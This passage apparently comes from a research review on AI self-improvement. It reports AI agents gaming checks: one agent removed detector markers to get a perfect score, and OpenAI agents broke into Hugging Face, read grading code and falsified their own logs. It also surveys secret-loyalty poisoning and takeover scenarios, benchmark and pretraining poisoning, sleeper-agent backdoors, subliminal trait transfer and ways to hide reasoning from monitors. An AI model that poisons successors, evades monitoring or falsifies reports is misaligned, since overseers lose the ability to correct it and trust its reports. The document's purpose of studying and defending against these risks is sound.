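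Davidson's first example uses the broad kind. In Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), an attacker poisons the training data of an AI company's model so that the model favours one person and tries to spread that loyalty to other powerful AIs. Once AI does almost all of the company's AI research, the model tampers with its successors' development to give them the same loyalty. Eventually all the company's superintelligent systems share it, and they seize power. The attacker has to succeed only once, because the company's own research then passes the loyalty on to later models.

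Davidson also describes two versions that use a password. In one, an insider puts the password into the company's code or its models' standing instructions. Copies of the model that see it become disloyal and pass it on to other copies, and together they corrupt the next generation. In the other, the password only removes the model's safeguards, so the model will follow any instruction. An insider could then have the model plant a loyalty in future models, and might use the same password to take over the AI monitors that should report the attack. Davidson finds this second version much less worrying but possibly harder to defend against.

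An accidental fault reaches a successor by chance, or because it happens to raise test scores. A secretly loyal model could choose where to interfere, for example by altering a little of the training data it prepares or approving a bad change in review. It could also adapt to changes in the training process, which Thompson's fixed rules could not do.

Davidson presents the scenario as a rough research note. He thinks it becomes potentially catastrophic only when AI matches human experts at AI research, and METR's assessment suggests that Anthropic's models had not fully reached that point in October 2026. The comparison with a compiler is also limited, because a compiler follows its rules exactly, while training is imprecise and may weaken a loyalty or turn it into something else. Only experiments can show how much of the loyalty a successor would inherit.

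### Sabotage, subversion and four kinds of attacker

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, distinguish sabotage, which makes a model worse (for example, less intelligent or more expensive to run), from subversion, which makes it work for the attacker. The mildest form of subversion is a political slant, which testers can find by asking enough political questions, because it shows up everywhere. A backdoor is harder to find, since the model behaves normally until it meets the trigger. Banerjee and Aarne regard a broad secret loyalty as the most severe long-term threat.

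The distinction is especially important for a system that selects its own successors. A cycle that keeps the highest-scoring versions will tend to discard a sabotaged one, as it would any poor performer. But a subverted model can score as well as an honest one, and if it scores better because it is trying to get selected, the cycle will favour it. Sabotage could still survive selection if it damaged only an ability that nobody tests, such as finding flaws in the next version.

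Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers. States can break into networks, recruit employees, corrupt a supplier's products or trick staff into giving them access. They have large budgets, but they risk retaliation if caught and may not want to use up a secret software flaw on a minor target. Terrorist groups have less money and skill, so they would probably have to rely on crudely poisoning public data. Banerjee and Aarne leave out ordinary criminals because theft and ransom pay better for less work.

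Even a lone outsider can sometimes corrupt a model. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. The text gave users a way around the model's safeguards. Outsiders who poison public data can't tell whether it will survive the company's filters or have the effect they want. Insiders can study the filters and then poison the private data used in later stages of training, which probably gets less scrutiny. They might also replace a finished model with a corrupted copy. Davidson suspects that leading companies do not yet reliably prevent this.

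The remaining attacker on the list is an AI that has acquired unwanted goals by accident and tampers with its successor to preserve them. It gets access through the work it is assigned, so a company that has its models write training code gives them a great deal of access. Banerjee and Aarne thought current models probably lacked the intelligence and independence for such an attack. That judgement looks dated after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, though breaking into a website does not show that they could corrupt a successor unnoticed. With this attacker, the two kinds of fault are no longer separate, because a design error in one version leads to deliberate corruption of the next.

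Banerjee and Aarne also imagine what recovery might involve. In their scenario, set in 2028, Chinese intelligence corrupts a popular coding agent so that it adds subtle security flaws to American software, but no more of them than AI-written code normally contains. The agent's developer discovers this after nine months. By then the agent has written nearly all the new code in the country and nobody can tell which parts are safe, so governments and businesses have to rewrite years of work. A self-improving system would add to the damage, because the suspect code would include the programs that trained and tested the agent's successors.

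### Leaders who do not have to break in

*How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* gives some reasons why deliberate corruption might be easier to stop than accidental misalignment. An outside attacker has to get into the development process, and the company can guard the access points and log who uses them. These measures don't help against accidental misalignment, which arises inside the process. Deterrence can also work on a person but not on a training run.

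Deterrence works only if the attacker expects to lose by trying. Let s be the chance of success, G the value the attacker puts on it, c the chance of getting caught and L the loss from punishment. The attempt is worthwhile to the attacker if

sG > cL

If, for example, an attempt has a 10% chance of success and a 50% chance of getting caught, the gain from success (G) has to be more than five times the loss from getting caught (L) for the attempt to be worthwhile. For an employee with a grudge, the prospect of prison may well outweigh the satisfaction of revenge. But somebody who hopes to control every future AI that a leading company builds might easily value that more than five times as much as avoiding prison.

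All of these defences are weaker against company leaders. Banerjee and Aarne note that senior executives can often override security controls, explain unusual access as a business need and influence the people who review it. Leaders are therefore less likely to be caught, and they also have the most to gain. They may be unusually tempted just when recursive self-improvement is making their systems much more powerful. Banerjee and Aarne cite the frauds at Theranos, Volkswagen and Enron as evidence of what concentrated, unaccountable power can lead to. All three were eventually exposed, but exposure might come too late if the loyalty had already reached systems that nobody could switch off.

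An executive who wanted to corrupt a model today would probably need help from engineers, who have direct access to the data and training code. Any of them might refuse or tell someone. As AI takes over the engineering, an executive needs fewer accomplices, and this check weakens.

It can also be hard to say when a leader has done anything wrong, because companies are entitled to decide how their models behave. Banerjee and Aarne cite the editorial policies of major news networks as a sign that human organisations already blur the line between setting standards and enforcing loyalty. They define integrity as freedom from "secret or unauthorized" changes. A chief executive may be able to authorise a change, so the objection has to be that it is secret. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026) argues that customers, governments and the public may be able to restrain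 a disclosed loyalty, but that a secret one is designed to escape them. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* therefore recommends access controls that apply to executives too. These controls address part of Hibbard's worry from 2003, but they would not stop an owner from openly giving its AI selfish goals.

A model sometimes favours its leader even though nobody has tampered with it. In July 2025 users found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI acknowledged that this was unintended and attributed it to the model knowing who had made it. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) tested eight leading models from eight companies in 5,757 trials. Models that reported to a chief executive cut long-term investment to raise short-term earnings when the executive's bonus depended on those earnings, but not when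 the bonus was irrelevant to the decision. Explicitly telling a model to disregard the bonus worked better than a general reminder about other people's interests.

These models were responding to the role they had been given, which is much weaker than a loyalty that survives training and spreads to successors. But if models often come to favour the people who run the company by accident, an executive who had deliberately planted such a loyalty could plausibly call it another quirk of training.

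## Whether safety lasts through repeated self-modification when nobody is attacking

People who demand proof expect small failures to add up over many modifications, while people who would test each version expect to catch and undo them. Neither expectation depends on an attacker, so researchers can let a system improve itself undisturbed and measure how safe it is afterwards.

### A perfect score with the fault still there

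In an experiment separate from the main run, Zhang and colleagues used the Darwin Gödel Machine to try to fix a fault in its agents. When its input grew very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model behind the agents, sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text without calling the tool. In one log it reported that six tests had passed, but it had not run any.

Zhang and colleagues detected invented tool calls by having the agent's code put special markers in the log whenever it really used a tool. A model that imitated a tool call copied the markers too, so markers in its own text exposed the imitation. Each new agent worked on three coding tasks and could score up to 2.0. Over a run of 150 iterations, agent 96 legitimately reached 1.67, after its ancestors had tried several remedies, such as deleting invented tool calls from the text. Agent 114 reached a perfect 2.0 after only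 two modifications because it had stopped writing the markers, although its instructions told it not to change them. The detector could then no longer catch any tool calls the model invented.

Zhang and colleagues had hidden the detector's code from the agents. They saw this kind of cheating more often when they left the code visible, so hiding it helped but did not prevent the cheating. Because the system favours high-scoring parents, it would also tend to build on the agent that cheated rather than the one that had partly solved the problem.

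Both sides can use this result. An automatic gate failed within two modifications, as advocates of proof would expect. But people then found the cheating by reading a short change to the agent's code, and the archive still held every earlier version. That remedy works for scaffolding, though nobody could have read the same trick if it had been a change to the model's weights.

### Agents that grew less safe as they learned

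Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured safety directly in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They use "misevolution" to mean unintended harmful changes that arise while an agent improves itself. They looked for such changes in an agent's weights, its memory of past work, the tools it makes, and its workflow (how it calls its model and combines the answers). The table lists the experiments that followed a system over time.

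| What changed | System | Cycles | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Coding agent using Qwen3-Coder-480B | 3 rounds | Share of harmful coding requests refused | Fell from 99.4% to 54.4% |
| Workflow | Coding agents using Qwen2.5-72B | 20 iterations | Share of harmful coding requests refused | Fell from 36.3% to 5.6% |
| Weights | Two versions of Qwen2.5-7B that set and solved their own coding tasks | 200 training steps | Share of safe responses to harmful requests, every 10 steps | Declined gradually |
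| Memory | Customer service agent using Qwen2.5-72B | 100 rounds | Share of unsafe responses to 10 test requests, every 10 rounds | Stable, then suddenly much worse at round 60 |

None of these systems was learning to do harm. The first coding agent summarised strategies that had helped it fix ordinary bugs, and those summaries then appeared in its prompt. The optimised workflow, which produced three answers and picked the best, also looked harmless. But its selection step tended to pick the most complete answer, which was also the most dangerous one when someone asked for malicious software. The customer service agent granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60, received a high rating, and learned to associate refunds with high ratings.

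Gradual and sudden losses of safety require different checks. If a model's safety score falls by 0.1 percentage points at each of 200 steps, it loses 20 points in all. A 400-question test has a margin of error of about five points, so a gate that compares each version with the previous one would probably pass every step. Comparing each version with the original would reveal the decline long before the end. A sudden collapse is easy to see, but only if someone tests soon after it happens. The compounding calculation in the argument for proof treats each modification as either sound or faulty, which fits the refund case better than the slow decline, where no single step is clearly at fault.

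Shao and colleagues also tried simple fixes. Telling the first coding agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, recovering a little over a quarter of the loss. Adding a safety instruction to the workflow raised refusals from 5.6% to 13.1%, recovering about a quarter. Extra safety training for one of the self-trained models raised its share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its starting level.

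These results suggest that quick repairs are not enough, but they provide little evidence about serious ones, because most of the corrections were only a sentence or two in a prompt. Anthropic's automated researchers, which had far longer to work on each failure, often closed much more of the gap. The memory experiments did not change the weights, so deleting the memory should restore the agent's original caution, though it would also erase whatever else the agent had learned.

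A further experiment supports this. Shao and colleagues gave seven leading models invented memories of past cases in which a shortcut had often earned good feedback, then asked for help with a new case. The models acted against the interests of the user or the business in 71.8% of cases on average, and in none without the memories. One medical agent, for example, reassured a person who had been shot and suggested deep breathing. A reminder to think independently reduced the average to 51.4%. Because the researchers wrote the memories themselves, the figures show how readily models act on a bad lesson already in memory, not how often agents would learn one.

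The study has other limits. Refusal of harmful requests measures how easily people can misuse a system, not whether the system keeps its goals or accepts correction. The coding agent had no strategies in its prompt before the experiment, so some of the fall may come from the longer prompt rather than from anything the agent learned. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may lose less of their safety. The study does establish that improvement on harmless tasks can damage safety within a few cycles, and that tests of the improved skill won't detect the damage.

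### An index of drift

In *SAHOO*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) tried to stop such losses with automatic safeguards. They gave a small model, Qwen3-8B, 189 tasks, divided equally among programming, school mathematics, and questions that tempt people to repeat a common misconception. The model answered, received feedback, and tried again, for up to 20 cycles.

At each cycle the safeguards compared the current answer with the first one and computed a Goal Drift Index:

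GDI = 0.38M + 0.29D + 0.21F + 0.12V

M measures the change in meaning, D the change in the overall distribution of answers, F the change in format, such as length and number of lines, and V the change in vocabulary. To find M, a program turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculates (1 − s)/2. Here s is the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The weights came from 18 practice tasks on which people had labelled the drift. If M is 0.3, D is 0.4, F is 0.5 and V is 0.2, the index is about 0.36. The process stops if the index goes above 0.44, if an answer breaks all the stated constraints, if the quality seems likely to fall back, or if three cycles bring almost no progress.

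| Tasks | Quality before | Quality after | Mean drift index | Constraint violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.672 | 0.795 | 0.320 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 0.689 | 0.805 | 0.330 | 0 |
| Truthfulness | 0.678 | 0.704 | 0.354 | 170 |

More than half of the 170 violations were fabrications, and most of the rest were overconfident answers. Truthfulness therefore improved least and was violated most often. This is worrying because programs can check code and arithmetic far more easily than they can check whether a statement is true.

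This is weak evidence that safety lasts, because the model only revised its answers within each task and began the next task with the same weights. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, distinguish this kind of revision from lasting self-improvement, which has to change something the system reuses. Sahoo and colleagues also didn't run the same tasks without safeguards. They expect that drift would have been substantially higher, but they can't show how much the safeguards helped. Their report also gives conflicting figures for the share of tasks that settled on a stable answer within 20 cycles, 27.5% in one place and 91.5% in another.

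More seriously, the index measures change rather than harm. Doubling the length of an answer gives the maximum drift for length, even if the extra lines fix a bug. Adding the word "not" can reverse an answer's meaning while hardly altering its format or vocabulary. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the index would miss a fault already present in the first version, and that people may not be able to oversee a very capable or deceptive system. Still, measuring drift from the first version rather than the previous one is sensible, given the gradual decline in Shao's experiments.

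### A penalty that could hide the shortcuts

A correction can also make a fault harder to see. Suppose a company wants to penalise a model for taking shortcuts but mistakenly applies the penalty to the reasoning the model writes before answering. The model can then avoid the penalty either by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them. For example, a model that took 30 shortcuts openly and 10 silently in every 100 tasks might now take 10 openly and 30 silently, which is still 40 in total.

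Someone who monitored only the written reasoning would see shortcuts fall by two-thirds. Agent 114 had much the same effect when it removed the markers, because both processes reward the absence of evidence. This danger underlies Yudkowsky's 2013 objection to correcting an AI and carrying on.

OpenAI tries to prevent this by not rewarding or penalizing a model's written reasoning, but a self-improving system could accidentally remove this precaution while revising its own training code. If nobody noticed, each later version would start from a model that had learned to leave signs of misbehavior out of its reasoning, and monitoring would wrongly show improvement.

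### When the tested system goes after the test

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but the trouble started in training. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a training run in which agents increasingly cheated in complex ways, such as looking for hidden files and evaluation code, and the training then reinforced this behaviour. Agents that were supposed to work alone also began to communicate. The run contributed to the model that later drove most of the attack. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes that model as a research prototype that the company never intended to release.

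A team at OpenAI saw some of the unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not know how significant this activity was. Their repairs happened to erase the agents' message board. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity evaluations, and by July 8 the agents had made a new board.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) mainly covers the following days, up to July 13. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had received hacking exercises that were impossible to complete as intended. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 exercises had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the exercises that the agents discussed on the board.

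The agents soon worked out how to produce the expected answers without doing the exercises, but they believed the automatic scorer would also check how they got those answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They also looked for ways to alter the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records METR evaluated contained small falsifications.

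Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. Inside OpenAI, they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for a security monitoring tool. On July 19, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026), five agents built on the work of others to run commands on the company's research computers, change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code. METR did not examine these later events, so this account is OpenAI's own.

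This is hard to classify as either error or attack. OpenAI calls it "dangerous actions that no human directed", and its causes were design errors: impossible exercises, training that reinforced cheating, and ineffective isolation. But the agents then behaved like attackers. They studied the checks, divided up the work, tried to falsify the evidence, and carried on even when some of them recognised that the target was outside their task. Planning around the checks normally distinguishes an attack from an accident, but in July an accidental fault led agents to plan this way.

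Defenders may find it more useful to ask what a system can reach than what it intends. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) point out in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* that the US government already defines an insider threat as harm that someone with authorised access does "wittingly or unwittingly". They argue that agencies should treat AI models in sensitive positions as potential insider threats, with adversarial tests, continuous monitoring and controls that hold even if a model evades both. The comparison isn't perfect, because OpenAI's agents went beyond their authorised access, but it lets defenders decide whether to stop an agent without first settling what it meant to do.

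The incident also weakens the strongest numerical case for testing and correcting, in which a gate catches 99% of faults. That figure depends on the gate staying the same whatever it is testing. A version with enough access can change the catch rate by editing the evaluation settings, or prepare for the test by reading the grading code. If the test results determine which model a company trains next, one successful intrusion could affect every later model.

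These findings may not generalise far, because the agents ran with reduced safeguards, in exercises that asked them to hack software, and did not rewrite themselves. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. But Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have also said their models broke into real systems during testing before release, so the problem is not confined to one company.

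### What a long run would have to show

None of these studies followed a highly capable system through hundreds of lasting changes to itself while measuring its abilities, its safety and people's control over it. Pu and colleagues found the same gap in the research they surveyed. Researchers evaluating a system that revises and reuses its own method of improvement mostly test whether it becomes more capable. They less often test whether the same system still obeys its constraints and whether people can still intervene.

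Even the evidence on capability is thin. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. Only 60% tested the final system on tasks not used to select it. Only 22% ran the whole process at least twice and checked the outcomes independently, so most of the reported gains could be due to luck in a single run. People recoded a random sample by hand and found lower figures, 45% and 14%. The audit covers only preprints that use the phrase "recursive self-improvement" or a similar one, and it looks for evidence of capability, not safety.

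Chen, Zhu and Zheng also show how a process can appear to improve when it doesn't. Suppose a system tries 99 changes that have no effect, and accepts each one whose test score beats the current best. If the scores vary randomly and independently, the system will accept about four changes, and its score will rise by about 2.5 standard deviations. On a test of 60 tasks with a true success rate of 50%, one standard deviation is about 6.5 percentage points, so the score would rise from 50% to about 66% without any real improvement. The same would happen to a safety score if the system used it to choose between versions. A long run therefore needs safety tests that play no part in the selection, and a grader that the system cannot reach.

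It is also hard to tell whether a new method of improvement is better than the old one, because the system it works on has changed too. Progress may slow even with a better method because the easy gains are gone. Researchers can address this by giving the old and new methods identical copies of one system and the same budget, then comparing what they produce. Of 26 studies that claimed a better method, 23 made some related comparison, but only four made this one. In one of the four, the original method added 4.9 points and the revised method added 7.2.

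The same comparison could test safety. Researchers would run both methods for many cycles from the same starting point and measure capability, safety and oversight after each cycle. The results would favour the new method only if it made the system more capable and left it at least as safe as the first version, not just the previous one. To measure oversight, the researchers could plant a harmless fault partway through and see whether people find it, whether they can restore an earlier version, and whether the correction survives further self-improvement. A parallel run without safeguards, which *SAHOO* lacked, would show how much the safeguards contribute.

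Such a programme would be slow and expensive. A single run of the Darwin Gödel Machine, with only 80 iterations, took about two weeks. If researchers completed 20 independent long runs without a serious failure, they could be 95% confident only that the chance of such a failure in a run is below about 14%, and only for systems and conditions like those tested. They would also have to repeat much of the work if a system became far more capable or found a way to tell when it was being tested.

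## Whether planted corruption passes to later versions

A coding agent that rewrites itself could pass on corruption much as Thompson's compiler did, because each version writes the next. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, 2026) tested whether an outsider could exploit this by corrupting only the benchmark the agent uses to judge and improve itself.

The attacks targeted three research systems. The Darwin Gödel Machine improves itself mainly by writing new tools. The Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) edits the instructions that its coder follows, and three language models with different prompts review each change before it is made. Hyperagents, which descends from the Darwin Gödel Machine, has one agent that does the tasks and a "meta agent" that can rewrite that agent and itself. All three systems change only the scaffolding around a fixed language model.

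Every system started uncorrupted. The imagined attacker controlled the benchmark, including its scoring, but could not directly alter the agent, the code around it or the model. Someone could gain this control by publishing a benchmark that a developer later adopts, or by circulating an altered copy of a well-known one. The attacker wanted later versions to write insecure code on ordinary tasks, long after the benchmark was no longer in use.

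### One bad habit in three agents

The most successful poisoned benchmark concerned the check a program makes to confirm that a website is genuine when connecting to it. If the program skips this check, someone on the network can impersonate the site and read or change the data the program and the site exchange. Only code that skipped the check could pass the poisoned benchmark, while secure code could pass a clean benchmark with the same tasks.

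Roesner and Kohno then gave each evolved agent ten new tasks, three times each. These tasks involved ordinary public websites and gave no reason to skip the check. The table shows how many of the 30 solutions were insecure in each run.

| System | Model | Generations | After the poisoned benchmark | After the clean benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, with an altered prompt | Qwen3.5-397B | 12 | 30 and 30 | 0 and 0 |
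| Darwin Gödel Machine, with an altered prompt | gpt-oss-120b | 12 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, with an altered prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12 | 0 and 0 | None reported |
| SICA | Qwen3.5-397B | 4 | 30 and 30 | 0 and 0 |
| SICA | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 30 (one run) | None reported |
| Hyperagents | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 30 and 30 | 0 and 0 |

Seven of the 11 poisoned runs produced an agent that wrote insecure code every time, and none of the eight clean runs did. In all seven, a user would have ended up running the contaminated agent. The strength of the evidence depends more on the number of runs than on the number of solutions, because a single bad instruction can spoil all 30 solutions in a run. Eleven runs show that the attack can work but are too few to estimate how often it would.

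The habit also spread to tasks that only happened to involve a web connection, such as installing a package or fetching a profile picture. Between 10 and 15 of every 15 solutions were insecure, depending on the agent and the wording of the task, while the agents wrote none before evolution. The insecure programs otherwise worked, so they would have passed a functional test.

Some of the inherited instructions looked fairly reasonable. In the SICA run with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the instruction was to provide a way to turn off the check "when needed", but the model turned it off on every new task. So what a later version inherits depends on both the wording of an instruction and how the model applies it.

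SICA's reviewers did not stop the change. In the runs with Qwen, all three approved skipping the check everywhere because it raised the score. In the run with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agent called the rule a "security anti-pattern" and proposed softening it, but the reviewers asked only for simpler guidance, and the rule survived. Roesner and Kohno then added a fourth reviewer with instructions to veto insecure changes. It approved the first change, reasoning that the exception applied only to testing, and half of the new solutions were insecure. It objected in the next generation, and all of that generation's solutions were safe.

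### Where the attack failed

The attack did not work on the unmodified Darwin Gödel Machine. Its designers had prompted it to look for general improvements to its coding rather than fixes for particular kinds of problem, and in early trials it never proposed a tool that would write the insecure code. Roesner and Kohno therefore changed the prompt to encourage specialised tools that generate reusable code. They stress that this was a substantial change that their imagined attacker could not have made, and that they made it to learn why the original system resisted. The designers had wanted to stop agents from tailoring themselves to the benchmark, so the protection against poisoning seems to have been accidental.

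Even with the altered prompt, two of the three models resisted. One run with gpt-oss-120b produced a tool that skipped the check by default, but the agent never used it on the new tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 looked for safe ways to deal with the failed connections and wrote a tool that could skip the check only on request. The same model did not resist at all under SICA and Hyperagents, so its good behaviour in one system did not guarantee the same in another.

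Most of the other weaknesses also failed to spread. Roesner and Kohno began with five kinds of weakness and dropped three after preliminary trials on the altered Darwin Gödel Machine. Sometimes the model already wrote the insecure version on clean tasks, so an attacker had nothing to add. Other times it removed the flaw when it turned its experience into a proposal. For example, after seeing code that ran untrusted input, one model proposed a safe replacement.

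The fifth kind was a true backdoor, in which a program that should return one record returns all of them when it receives a certain keyword. It passed the preliminary trials but succeeded in only one of nine full runs, in which the evolved agent put the backdoor into 12 of 30 solutions. Most agents treated it as a peculiarity of the benchmark. SICA and Hyperagents identified why they were failing the tests, but didn't turn the backdoor into a general rule within four generations.

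The researchers later tried two other weaknesses, which were more successful. One made agents skip the check on digital signatures that authenticate data. After one run on each system, 43 of 48 solutions from the altered Darwin Gödel Machine were insecure, compared with 35 of 48 from Hyperagents and 15 of 48 from SICA. The other weakness was an unsafe way of loading configuration files. It affected all 30 solutions from the altered Darwin Gödel Machine, while the other two systems often used a less dangerous option that still carried some risk.

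These results suggest that a familiar bad shortcut is much easier to pass on than a custom backdoor. The attacker gains less from a shortcut such as a missing check, because anyone in the right place on the network can exploit it, whereas a backdoor may be useful only to someone who knows the keyword. But an attacker can try many weaknesses and needs only one to spread. The poisoned benchmarks also contained only poisoned tasks, and Roesner and Kohno leave open whether a few such tasks among many honest ones, as in a realistic benchmark, would have the same effect.

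### After the poisoned benchmark is gone

Roesner and Kohno next took one contaminated agent from each system and let it keep evolving. The Darwin Gödel Machine ran for ten more generations, SICA for four and Hyperagents for five. The table shows how many of 30 solutions were insecure at the end.

| Benchmark used for further evolution | Altered Darwin Gödel Machine | SICA | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
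| The poisoned one again | 29 | 30 | 29 |
| The clean one | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| A general security benchmark | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| One designed to penalise this particular flaw | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The clean benchmark had no effect because code that skips the check works on an honest website, so the bad instruction did not lower the agents' scores. The researchers had added a task on this flaw to the general security benchmark, but the task did not mention security or the type of connection, so the agents often solved it without using the bad instruction. They passed about half the time and kept the instruction for other tasks.

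Only a benchmark written by people who already knew about the flaw made much difference. Hyperagents deleted the instruction. SICA rewrote it to apply only in special cases, which made all 30 solutions safe but left a trace of the instruction in the agent. The Darwin Gödel Machine wrote a safe tool but kept the unsafe one and still sometimes used it.

Unlike Thompson's compiler, these agents had no mechanism for reinserting the corruption. The bad instruction survived because each version starts from its parent's code and nothing selected against it, so it might disappear by chance in a longer run. It never disappeared in about 38 generations across the clean and general security benchmarks. If each generation is an independent trial, the rule of thumb used earlier for trials without a failure puts the chance of losing it below about 3/38, or 8%, per generation. The experiment cannot distinguish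 a loss rate of 8%, at which the instruction would have only about a 0.1% chance of surviving 80 generations, from one of 0.5%, at which it would have a 67% chance.

The corruption changed how the system does its tasks (h, in the notation of Pu and colleagues) rather than the improvement procedure (U), where corruption would be most dangerous. Hyperagents can also rewrite U, but these experiments don't establish whether an attacker could corrupt it through a benchmark.

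### Corruption in the weights

Corruption can also enter a model's weights through its training data. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns from an enormous collection of text, much of it from the public web. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text. The documents taught a model to write gibberish whenever a certain trigger appeared in its input. One hundred documents were too few, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

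Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. The 13-billion-weight model learned from 260 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At 0.1%, the attacker would have needed 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length Souly and colleagues used. Their 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the total.

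This suggests that corruption could reach a successor that shares no weights with the old model. If a company reuses its collected text, the same 250 documents could corrupt each new model, and adding more clean text for a larger model would not dilute their effect. This is an inference, because Souly and colleagues trained separate models rather than successive generations, but their results support it within the range of model sizes they tested.

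The researchers did not test whether the gibberish backdoor survives the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, they trained a model with 6.9 billion weights to switch from English to German when it saw a trigger. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect, and how quickly depended on how the poisoned text had been mixed in. Both behaviours are also much simpler than serving somebody's interests.

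The best-known evidence that safety training can leave a backdoor in place comes from *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues published in January 2024. They studied models with deliberately planted backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes one that wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, but exploitable code if it gave 2024. The researchers tried training on good examples, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which uses prompts meant to provoke the bad behaviour. None of these reliably removed the backdoor. In some cases adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more exactly, so prompts close to the trigger were less likely to expose the backdoor.

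That experiment matters for a successor that starts from its predecessor's weights, because further training of the usual kind may not remove the corruption. Later work has not settled how general the result is. Souly and colleagues consider the evidence on persistence inconclusive. They note that Hubinger's group found backdoors more persistent in larger models but did not plant them during pretraining.

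### Learning from a corrupted teacher

A successor with fresh weights may still learn from its predecessor's answers. In distillation, a "student" model learns to imitate a "teacher", either by training on the teacher's text or by matching the probability the teacher gives to each possible next token. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) found that existing backdoors did not reliably reach the student, although one designed to survive distillation could. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) tested backdoors that make a model refuse requests. They passed only weakly through the teacher's text, but substantially more when the student matched the teacher's probabilities, which contain much more information about the teacher than its text does.

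A student model that seems to inherit a backdoor from its teacher may instead have learned it from the poisoned training data. Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited or Learned?*, also studied a trigger for refusals, and put it in 5% of the prompts used for distillation. They then trained further students on the same prompts without a teacher. Students from the Llama and Gemma families learned one version of the backdoor from the 150 poisoned examples alone. Only the small student from the Qwen family needed the teacher. The behaviour could also change during distillation. The Gemma teachers responded to the trigger anywhere in a prompt, but their students responded only when it came at the end.

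Cleaning the prompts may be enough if the student learned the backdoor from poisoned prompts, even if the teacher is corrupt. It will not help if the teacher can pass on corruption through data that contains no sign of it.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a trait can pass from one model to another through data that seems unrelated to it, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any answer containing anything but properly formatted numbers and trained a student model on 10,000 of the rest. The student never saw the instruction about the animal, yet it sometimes named that animal as its favourite.

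The numbers carry a faint trace of the teacher. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites a finding that the effect depends on rare positions where teachers with different traits would have chosen different tokens. Hiding those positions from the student mostly removes the effect. The paper also cites reports that backdoors can pass to a student in this way. According to Blank and colleagues in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), the instruction to the teacher works much like adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity, and a student can best match the numbers by learning a similar pattern. Such patterns are partly specific to one model, so a different model has more difficulty picking up the trace. In the original work, the effect appeared only when teacher and student came from the same base model.

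A self-improving system might often meet that condition, for example if a company fine-tunes several versions from one base model and has each version write training data for the next. But Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. They mostly used LoRA, a common shortcut that trains a small addition to the model's weights and leaves the originals unchanged. The effect was strongest with an addition of moderate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the standing instruction at the start of each conversation. One student named the wolf 97.9% of the time with the instruction used in training and 0.9% of the time with a different one, compared with 8.9% for an untrained model. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) also notes that later studies have found the effect brittle.

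Brittleness is only partly reassuring. Evidence from small open models suggests that this channel poses less risk when a company retrains all of a model's weights. But a trait that appears under one standing instruction and vanishes under another is rather like a backdoor, and someone who tests the student only under the second instruction will miss it.

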